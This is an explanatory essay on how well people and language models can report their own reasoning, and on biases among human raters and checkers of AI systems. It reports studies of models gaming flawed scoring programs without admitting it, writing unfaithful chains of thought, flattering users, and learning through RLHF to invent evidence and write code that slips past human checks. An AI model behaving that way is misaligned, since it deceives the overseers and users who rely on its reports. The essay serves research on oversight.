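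The result was weaker with faces, which the original study used. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Some choice blindness therefore seems to be politeness or a wish to cooperate, though how much is unclear. Either way, the invented reasons can mislead a listener, because they sound the same whether or not the speaker knows they are false.

People report how they reached an answer more accurately when they weigh something deliberately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. They inferred from the choices how much weight each person gave each feature, and compared these weights with the ones the person reported. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes,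 and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

These reports also pass Nisbett and Wilson's test, because people described how much weight they gave each feature more accurately than observers did, even though the observers saw all of a person's choices and earned more for accurate guesses. The conditions were favourable, since participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature. Accuracy varied a great deal between people, and those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than the rest.

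The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Someone choosing a home knows that size matters to them because they thought about size. The shoppers choosing stockings were influenced by which pair lay on the right, but they did not think about position. People can therefore report accurately on the values they applied while missing other influences on their choice.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

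Researchers can compare a language model's explanation of how it reached an answer with the calculation it performed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one case, the model correctly answered 36 + 59 without writing out any steps.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the total, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The model has in effect memorised, like an entry in an addition table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The paths combine near the end to give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

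These two crude results are enough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The candidates are 85, 95 and 105, so the rough path picks out the right one as long as its estimate is off by less than 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, which starts with the ones because the tens depend on the carry. The researchers found no carrying in the model's calculation. The two paths run in parallel, and the rough estimate replaces the carry.

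The model's explanation comes from the same kind of source as the shoppers' reasons. When asked how it added, the model gives the usual account of addition, which it learned from the many descriptions in its training text. Its ability to add developed separately, as a by-product of learning to predict text, and no text describes the resulting method.

The tracing also has limits. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's companion paper on the method, explains that the researchers follow the steps in a "replacement model", in which simpler parts approximate some of the original model's parts. But other researchers, using other methods and models, have also found methods of arithmetic that aren't taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by rotating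 it. If one turn stands for ten, 36 ends six tenths of the way round a turn and 59 ends nine tenths of the way round. Adding these fractions gives one and a half turns, which ends halfway round, at 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

If an AI model wrongly explains how it did a sum, the error does little harm because anyone can check the answer. A wrong explanation would matter more if the model had turned down a loan application and the applicant had no other information about why.

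### Testing reasoning with a hint

The model explained its addition after answering. There is more reason to trust a chain of thought, because it comes before the answer and feeds into it. Herbert Simon and K. Anders Ericsson made a similar distinction for people. They argued, against Nisbett and Wilson, that people who think aloud while they work give useful reports because they are voicing what is already on their minds. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990), Hurlburt treated the dispute as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become.

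Researchers can't trace every step of a long chain of thought, so they test its faithfulness by changing the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned what had influenced their answers when they wrote out their reasoning. In one test, the prompts began with worked examples, rearranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models often followed the pattern on new questions where (A) was wrong. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning almost never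 mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. Instead, the models justified the favoured answer on its merits, much as shoppers who chose the right-most stockings gave reasons other than position.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They put six kinds of hint in the prompts, including a mention that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and what looked like the code for grading the test.

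Some answers change by chance whenever a prompt changes, and the researchers corrected for this. Suppose there are four options, and after a hint 30 answers move to the hinted option while 6 move to the other two, an average of 3 each. About 3 of the 30 would then have moved anyway, which leaves 27 attributable to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 9 cases, the score is 9/27, or 33%.

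When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for hints that involved something improper, such as answers obtained without permission. Training that rewarded right answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the gains levelled off well short of full disclosure. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit flaws deliberately placed in their scoring program almost every time, but in five of six settings their reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

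A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so a hint of this kind can influence it without appearing in the written reasoning. Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that this limits what the test can show. When they used clues that a model could exploit only after some calculation, the calculation almost always appeared in the reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting elaborate schemes than simple prejudices.

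Recent results fit this distinction. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the answers of 16 recent models depended on individual written steps. In the general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, answers depended on fewer than 18% of steps. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with rewards to reason before answering, they depended on 74–88% of steps on five of six tasks, and a single step alone almost never gave the answer. On the sixth task, a set of medical questions, the figure was 24%. More reasoning text doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. Grok-4's reasoning mode was less faithful than its ordinary mode when judging whether a review was favourable.

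The paper calls the unneeded steps "decorative", which may be too harsh. A capable model can recognize that a review is hostile without reasoning about it, and if one step repeats another, removing either doesn't change the answer. An unneeded step may still accurately explain why the answer is right, but it can't serve as a record of how the model reached it.

The rates also depend on what counts as a mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with their final answers, because a model can acknowledge a hint in one and leave it out of the other. Someone who reads only the answer may get a less complete account. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines the software that decides whether a text acknowledges a hint. A rate of 25% in one study and 60% in another may therefore not mean that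 the second model acknowledges hints more often.

### What models can report about themselves

These findings don't rule out that models have some access to their own processing. To test this, researchers need to know what is happening inside a model before they ask it, and one way is to put something there themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) first finds the pattern of activations associated with a concept, for example by comparing a text in capital letters with the same text in lower case. He then adds the pattern to the model's activations while it works on something unrelated, and asks whether it detects an injected thought. *CogBias* uses the same method but subtracts the pattern to remove a bias.

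In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported and named an injected thought about 20% of the time. With nothing injected, it did not claim to notice anything. It sometimes reported the thought before writing anything related to it, so in those cases it couldn't have worked out the thought by reading its own words.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a test of choice blindness. He made it look as if the model had answered a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model apologised and called it an accident. But when he had also injected the concept of bread into its processing of the earlier text, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. This suggests that the model was consulting some trace of its earlier state, which is more than Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers were doing. However,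 the trace came from Lindsey's injection, and the model had made up the reason.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found moderate detection rates for injected concepts and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be, so the ability seems to come more from that training than from learning to predict text. According to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a small 7-billion-parameter model can also learn to report injected concepts, including ones that did not appear in its training.

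It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on large open models. The models could often tell that something was unusual but not identify it. When they guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed less text to detect a disturbance than to name it. A report from such a model might justify a closer look, but its details could be invented.

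Injection also never occurs in ordinary use. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested something closer to what a checker would ask. It trained models to choose between things such as flats or holidays using randomly generated weights, so that a model might weigh natural light three times as heavily as quiet. The models then reported these weights with some accuracy, although no text had stated them. General knowledge of what people want in a flat would not have helped, because the weights were random. Further training made the reports more accurate. Morris and colleagues found the same kind of knowledge in people.

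*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) argues that a model can put only a small part of its processing into words. It compares this part with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought in people. On that theory, the brain does most of its work automatically, and the few contents that enter the workspace become available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses.

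Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). If nudging an activation tends to make the word "spider" more likely later on, the lens reads that activation as "spider", even if the model is currently writing about something else. The researchers call the set of such readable patterns the J-space, which occupies a band of the model's middle layers.

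If this account is right, a model could report what passes through the J-space but would have to guess at the rest, which may be why explanations fail in some places and not in others. The two paths that add 36 and 59 may lie outside the J-space, though that would need its own test. People are in a similar position with vision. Nisbett and Wilson remarked that it would be absurd to ask someone how much they had relied on converging lines to judge a distance.

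The lens finds only what a model tends to put into words, so it could miss a prejudice that shifts answers without making any particular word more likely. Because it averages over many contexts, it may also miss what an activation does in an unusual one, and unusual cases are often the ones a checker worries about. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, though the company invited outside commentaries. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), is by two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and points out that the findings don't settle whether a model has experiences. The lens may still help a checker find a concept that influenced the model but was missing from the model's explanation.

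### Habits that mislead a checker

A checker who reads a model's explanation is used to judging explanations from people, mostly by whether they are plausible. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that this is a weak test even for human explanations, because people base their explanations on what seems plausible. The test may be weaker still for models, which learned what counts as a good reason from human writing. Their explanations therefore draw on much the same reasons that the checker uses to judge them.

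Their test for self-knowledge offers a better standard. A checker could give the question and the answer to a second model that has no information about how the first one reached it, and ask the second model to explain the answer. If the second explanation is as good as the first, the first shows no sign of special knowledge about the process that produced the answer. The first explanation may still be a sound argument for the answer.

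People also treat an explanation as evidence of skill. A child who can explain carrying can probably add other numbers, because she learned the explanation and the method together. The model that described carrying had learned its explanation and its method separately, so its description gives little idea of which sums it will get wrong. A teacher who relied on that description would look for forgotten carries instead of rough estimates that are too far off.

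Confidence and detail are poor guides to whether a person's or an AI system's explanation is accurate. Raters could not use them to distinguish people's explanations for photographs they had chosen from their explanations for photographs that had been swapped in. In Chen and colleagues' tests, unfaithful chains of thought were on average longer than faithful ones. Experiments on checkers are needed to find out whether explanations persuade them anyway.

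Omissions are harder to interpret in a model's explanation than in a person's. A person who leaves something out may be hiding it or being polite, and many of Grassi and colleagues' participants told the truth once someone asked directly. A model could omit a hint from its reasoning because training rewarded a certain kind of text, or because the hint influenced the answer without ever being put into words. Asking the model again produces another explanation, which may be no more faithful than the first.

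But a checker can start a new conversation and ask a model the same question again with its first answer forgotten, which no psychologist can do with a person. Nisbett and Wilson could not make a shopper forget the stockings and choose again with the pairs in a different order, so they had to compare groups. If a model ranks ten job applicants and gives experience as the reason for its top choice, an employer can shuffle the applications and run the ranking several more times, each in a new conversation. If the top choice keeps changing with the order, experience was at most part of the reason, however convincing the model's explanation was.

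## Experiments on people who train AI systems

In preference training, developers usually record which answer a rater picked but not why, so the reward model has to infer what raters value from the picks alone. Researchers have measured several faults in these picks, and some have studied how a fault affects the finished model's behavior after training.

### From one comparison to a habit

Suppose a user asks how to make sloe gin, and a rater compares a confident answer with one that gives a better recipe but admits some doubt about how long to steep the berries. The rater picks the confident answer. The reward model had scored the two about equally, so training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the confident answer's score and lower the other's. The model uses the same numbers to score every other answer, so this pick may also slightly raise the scores of confident answers about tax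 or chest pain.

After many thousands of such adjustments, the reward model scores the language model's new answers in place of the raters. If raters often choose confident answers over accurate ones, the language model can learn to sound sure even on subjects that no rater saw.

Developers also shape the result when they choose the raters, write their instructions and decide how much of their time to pay for. Many developers have a language model make some of the comparisons, and the people who write its criteria then influence the result as much as the raters do.

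### Confident tone and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and unsure in others. Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors they found. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves, about 60 for each style of instruction.

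| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, reporting the fewest errors in the confident answers, which had the most. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The samples were also small, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either point to explain fully.

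The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. They had to check both answers for seven kinds of error in that time, and developers who pay for such short checks will mostly get first impressions.

First impressions also affected judgements that should have been independent of them. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

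Most preference training uses an overall verdict, and factual errors have only a modest effect on it. A separate group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on these scores would strongly reward giving an answer but only weakly reward getting it right. More confident answers also scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), though this may partly be because good answers tend to sound confident.

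Evidence is mixed on whether people prefer longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that they did until the answers began to repeat themselves. In the data behind *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), preferred answers were on average no longer than rejected ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites a model that learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to write longer but worse answers. Raters' preference for length evidently varies between data sets, so developers have to measure it before they correct for it.

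An easy remedy is to ask raters about specific errors before asking for an overall score. Crowdworkers who first went through a list of errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely. This helps raters who would otherwise forget to consider accuracy, but it does little for those who consider it and still can't tell that a confident statement is false. Those raters need more time or knowledge, which is why Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated raters.

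### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then measured how well each feature predicted which answer the rater preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

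A rater may pick an agreeable answer because they like agreement or because they can't tell that it is wrong. A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues isolates the second cause. Crowdworkers without internet access compared two kinds of reply to a user who believed one of 266 misconceptions. One kind explained the mistake, and the other, the highest-scoring of 4,096 replies written by a model, was meant to endorse it as persuasively as possible. The crowdworkers were not the user in the conversation, so a wish for flattery can't explain their choices. They mostly preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

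The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above the helpful correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above a correction that didn't explain why the user was wrong 95% of the time. Training on these scores would therefore have encouraged a model to explain its corrections, but given it little incentive to make corrections it couldn't explain.

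In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) objected that agreement is often the right response, for example when someone says that Paris is in France. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a language model judge whether the user's claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority's in 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers then compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable and the less agreeable answer.

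In the Anthropic data, from the same collection that Sharma and colleagues used, raters picked the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The rest were ties. This gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a data set with raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right.

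When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the preference for agreement varied sharply across the data sets, from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so some may have liked being told they were right. But the three groups also discussed different subjects under different instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that this caused the difference.

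Even when raters choose well, their choices can teach a reward model to favour agreement with the user. If most users in the data are right, agreement predicts those choices well, so the model may not learn to check whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to cases where the user needs correcting. Asking raters to watch for bias may not be enough, since *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

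Automated judges can also train models to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose written criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, and another with criteria that downplayed them. After 1,000 steps, the first model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than the second. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can produce sycophancy, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

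Training on an imperfect reward model doesn't always make sycophancy worse. When Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers less often gave way to the user's beliefs or repeated the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model came to repeat users' mistakes more often and to tailor its feedback on a text more closely to whether the user liked it. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so raters' choices are only part of the cause. The reward model consistently chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored.

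### What raters think they are teaching

A rater who compares two clips of a self-driving car may ask which drive was better or which one the car should learn from, and the answers can differ. Say a short road along a cliff is worth 10 to the passenger, a longer inland road is worth 6, and going over the edge is worth −100. A car that never slips should take the cliff road, but one that slips 5% of the time averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 there, so it should drive inland. A rater who watches this second car drive the cliff road perfectly, and assumes it will always drive that well, will teach it to take the cliff road.

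Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, prove a limit on the damage in a simple setting. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained agent loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ, a number below 1, says how much the agent values each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 costs at most 10, because in the worst case the agent is in that situation at every step and repeats the mistake. The proof assumes that raters choose without noise and that the agent learns each situation separately. A language model meets neither condition, since what it learns in one conversation affects its behaviour in others.

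Simulations on a small grid with a cliff showed the same problem. When the agent moved at random half the time, a rater who took this into account trained it to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed it was perfect. But when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, the rater who assumed it was perfect did better, 3.11 to 1.47.

The researchers then tested whether such beliefs affect real raters. Before comparing clips of a simulated car, some people watched a video of it driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Each comparison paired a faster drive with a more careful one, both legal. People who had seen the crash favoured the careful drives more than people who had seen the good driving did.

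The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the control group. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analysed only 138, mainly because many failed attention checks, and they counted only choices people were extremely confident about. The study is good evidence that a video can shift raters' choices, but weaker evidence that raters who see no video hold beliefs that spoil the data.

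The proposed remedy is to show raters clips of how the current system drives, including its failures, and to update the raters as the system improves. The clips must be representative, because a company that showed only good drives could use the same method to steer raters towards the verdicts it wanted.

People may also choose differently just because they know a machine is learning from them. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Participants who knew their responses would train an AI system refused unfair offers more often, giving up money to teach it fairness. They did so even when only other people would face the system later. Many kept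 refusing unfair offers in a later session, after the researchers had told them they were no longer training anything.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the data are for. They will mislead a developer who wants to predict which offers people accept, but they may give a better picture of what people think a system should do, because the participants were choosing as teachers and were willing to pay to do so. For either use, the choices are not a reliable record of how these people normally behave.

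Teaching also makes people generous with praise. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in language generation, notes that people who train agents give much more positive feedback than negative, which can lead an agent to avoid its goal. For example, if an agent gets praise for every step towards a door but none after going through it, it can get the most praise by never going through. Developers can avoid this problem by asking raters to compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, since a rater who likes both still has to say which is better.

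### What training did with raters' mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured how training a model on flawed judgements affects the people who judge its answers. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

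The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

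| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the answers, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. In the first row, people did worse after training than if they had tossed a coin. Laziness doesn't explain this, because people spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests for them after training than before.

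After training, the models were better at getting past people's checks. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards, it kept its argument consistent and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs also became harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a person had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its faults were easier for people to see.

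When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less, so the damage came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The damage was also hard to detect from the model's activations. A detection method that uses activations had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with the flawed reward.

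This experiment used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. But the mechanism it describes doesn't depend on human raters. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests, larger models learned to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring program almost every time. Replacing hurried raters with a program helps only if the program checks what the developer cares about.

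Another 2025 follow-up, *RLHS* by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, changed when raters judge an assistant's advice on matters such as what to buy. A rater who judges the advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. The researchers instead showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for feedback, for example that the television a user bought lacked a feature they needed. Models trained on this later feedback served users better than models trained on immediate feedback. The method addresses mistakes that users discover by acting on an answer, so it would help less with false statements they never have reason to test.

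### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

The remedies so far change what raters see or what the developer asks them. Tiffany Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead change how much the reward model learns from each comparison. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

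$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

In the main experiment, *k* = 30 and θ = 0.4. A choice with *D* = 0.2 then gets a β of 0.998 and counts almost fully, while one with *D* = 0.6 gets a β of 0.002 and hardly counts.

The researchers tested this on Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, reduced to one sound and one biased option each. No real raters took part. For each question, the researchers created three comparisons that favoured the biased option and one that favoured the sound one. The untrained model chose the sound option 42.4% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary training with β = 1 and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. When biased comparisons outnumbered sound ones by five to one, the model trained with the adjusted β still chose the sound option 53.5% of the time.

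A short calculation shows why ordinary training failed so badly and where the new method must also fail. Suppose *n* comparisons favour the sound option and *m* favour the biased one, with rationality parameters β_s and β_b. If the two options start with equal rewards, training raises the reward of the sound option above the other when

$$n\beta_s - m\beta_b > 0$$

With one sound comparison, three biased ones and the same β for all four, the left side is β − 3β = −2β. This is negative for any positive β, and every fixed value that Horter and colleagues tried failed. With weights of 0.998 for the sound comparison and 0.002 for each biased one, the left side is about 0.99, so the sound option wins. At these weights, one sound comparison could in principle outweigh about 400 biased ones.

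If every rater makes the same mistake, *n* is zero and the left side is −*m*β_b. Lowering β_b brings this closer to zero but can't make it positive. The reward model still learns the mistake, only more slowly, unless β_b is zero, in which case it learns nothing from these comparisons. It would need a negative β to learn the opposite of what raters chose, but the formula keeps β between 0 and 1. A developer would be justified in using a negative value only if they already knew that the raters were wrong and which answer was right.

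Sound comparisons on similar questions can help, because a reward model generalises. After a model trained on one set of questions, 44.3% of its answers to anchoring questions from another set were sound, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. But if an error runs through the whole data set, the model has no sound comparisons to generalise from. This can happen even when raters agree, because a well-known bias can mislead all of them at once, as *Bridging the Gap* points out. Horter and colleagues tested mixtures with up to five biased comparisons for each sound one, but they did not test a set with no sound comparisons.

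The same calculation shows why the judge has to look at the rater's choice as well as the question. If it looked only at the question, it would give every comparison on a tricky question the same low β, and the biased majority would still outweigh the other raters. When the researchers tried this on a smaller data set, the model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with no adjustment. When the judge considered only how biased the chosen answer was, the figure was 54.6%, though the test had just 21 questions.

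The method also depends on whether the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four it identified at close to chance, the share was at most 1 point higher. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases the judge tended to get wrong, and reversed its scores for those, so part of the correction came from people who already knew the right answers.

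This limits how well the method can correct the faults that researchers have measured in real raters. It may work well against a preference for padded answers, because a judge can spot padding and some raters resist it. Confident factual errors are harder to correct. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of them, so few comparisons would favour the correct answer, and a language model that treated the false statement as true wouldn't flag the choice. A developer would do better to pay experts to check a sample of such answers and add their comparisons to the data. If the flawed comparisons were then given less weight, a small number of expert ones could decide the result.

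### Raters who learn from the system

So far, this section has covered how raters influence AI systems, but the systems can also influence raters. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. People chose "sad" about 53% of the time, and an AI system trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. The system amplified the slight tendency in its training data because a system that is unsure can score well by favouring the more common answer.

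New participants then did the task with this system. They gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change theirs. Over time, their first answers shifted from an even split to about 56% "sad". When participants saw other people's answers instead of the system's, their answers did not shift comparably. When they worked with an accurate system, their judgements improved.

Glickman and Sharot didn't study professional raters, and judging faces at a glance is very different from comparing essays. But many raters spend months reading the output of one family of models. If their standards move towards what they read, each new round of comparisons will contain more of the system's bias, and the reward model will learn that bias as a human preference. Asking raters for their own view before they see the system's may not prevent this, since Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered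 first and their judgments still shifted towards the system's. A developer could test for this shift by giving the same comparisons to experienced raters and to people who have never worked with the system, then checking whether their choices differ.

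## Experiments on people who check AI systems' work

A checker's mistake can do harm immediately, because the agent then sends the email or the company releases the model, whereas a rater's mistake reaches users only after training has mixed it with thousands of other comparisons. Checkers also usually see the system's answer before they have formed a view, which changes how they judge.

### Automation bias

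Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Much of the early research concerned pilots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

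Someone who checks a coding agent's work may never look for a fault that the agent's report leaves out, and may also accept a claim in the report that the test log beside it contradicts.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The article covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the bias and override the output. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as lifts, that already have their own EU safety rules.

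An overseer who knows about automation bias still has to decide which outputs to doubt. Few people have time to check everything, so they check where they expect mistakes.

### Guessing where a model will fail

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form expectations about a language model's performance. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models.

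People saw most randomly paired questions as unrelated and kept their estimates the same. When they did revise, their revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict. They revised more often after the AI system gave a wrong answer than after it gave a right one. A mistake on an easy question tended to make them doubt the system on hard ones, while a correct answer to an easy question had little effect on their estimates.

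It is reasonable to judge a person's ability at one task from their performance on another, since someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at economics too. This works less well for a language model. Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly worked out how much of an income a household would spend, but got basic arithmetic wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on. Participants who saw that answer became more confident that the model could tell which of two stories described something clearly immoral, but it answered that question incorrectly. In one story the narrator stabs a man, and in the other he takes away his son's games for skipping school.

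Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can make more mistakes in use. Suppose model A can do arithmetic but no calculus. Model B can also do advanced calculus, but not the elementary calculus that students learn first. A user who tries out A will ask it only arithmetic questions, and A will get them all right. A user who sees B solve an advanced problem may ask it all three kinds of question, and if there are equally many of each, B will get a third of them wrong.

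To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fitted what eight models could do:

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

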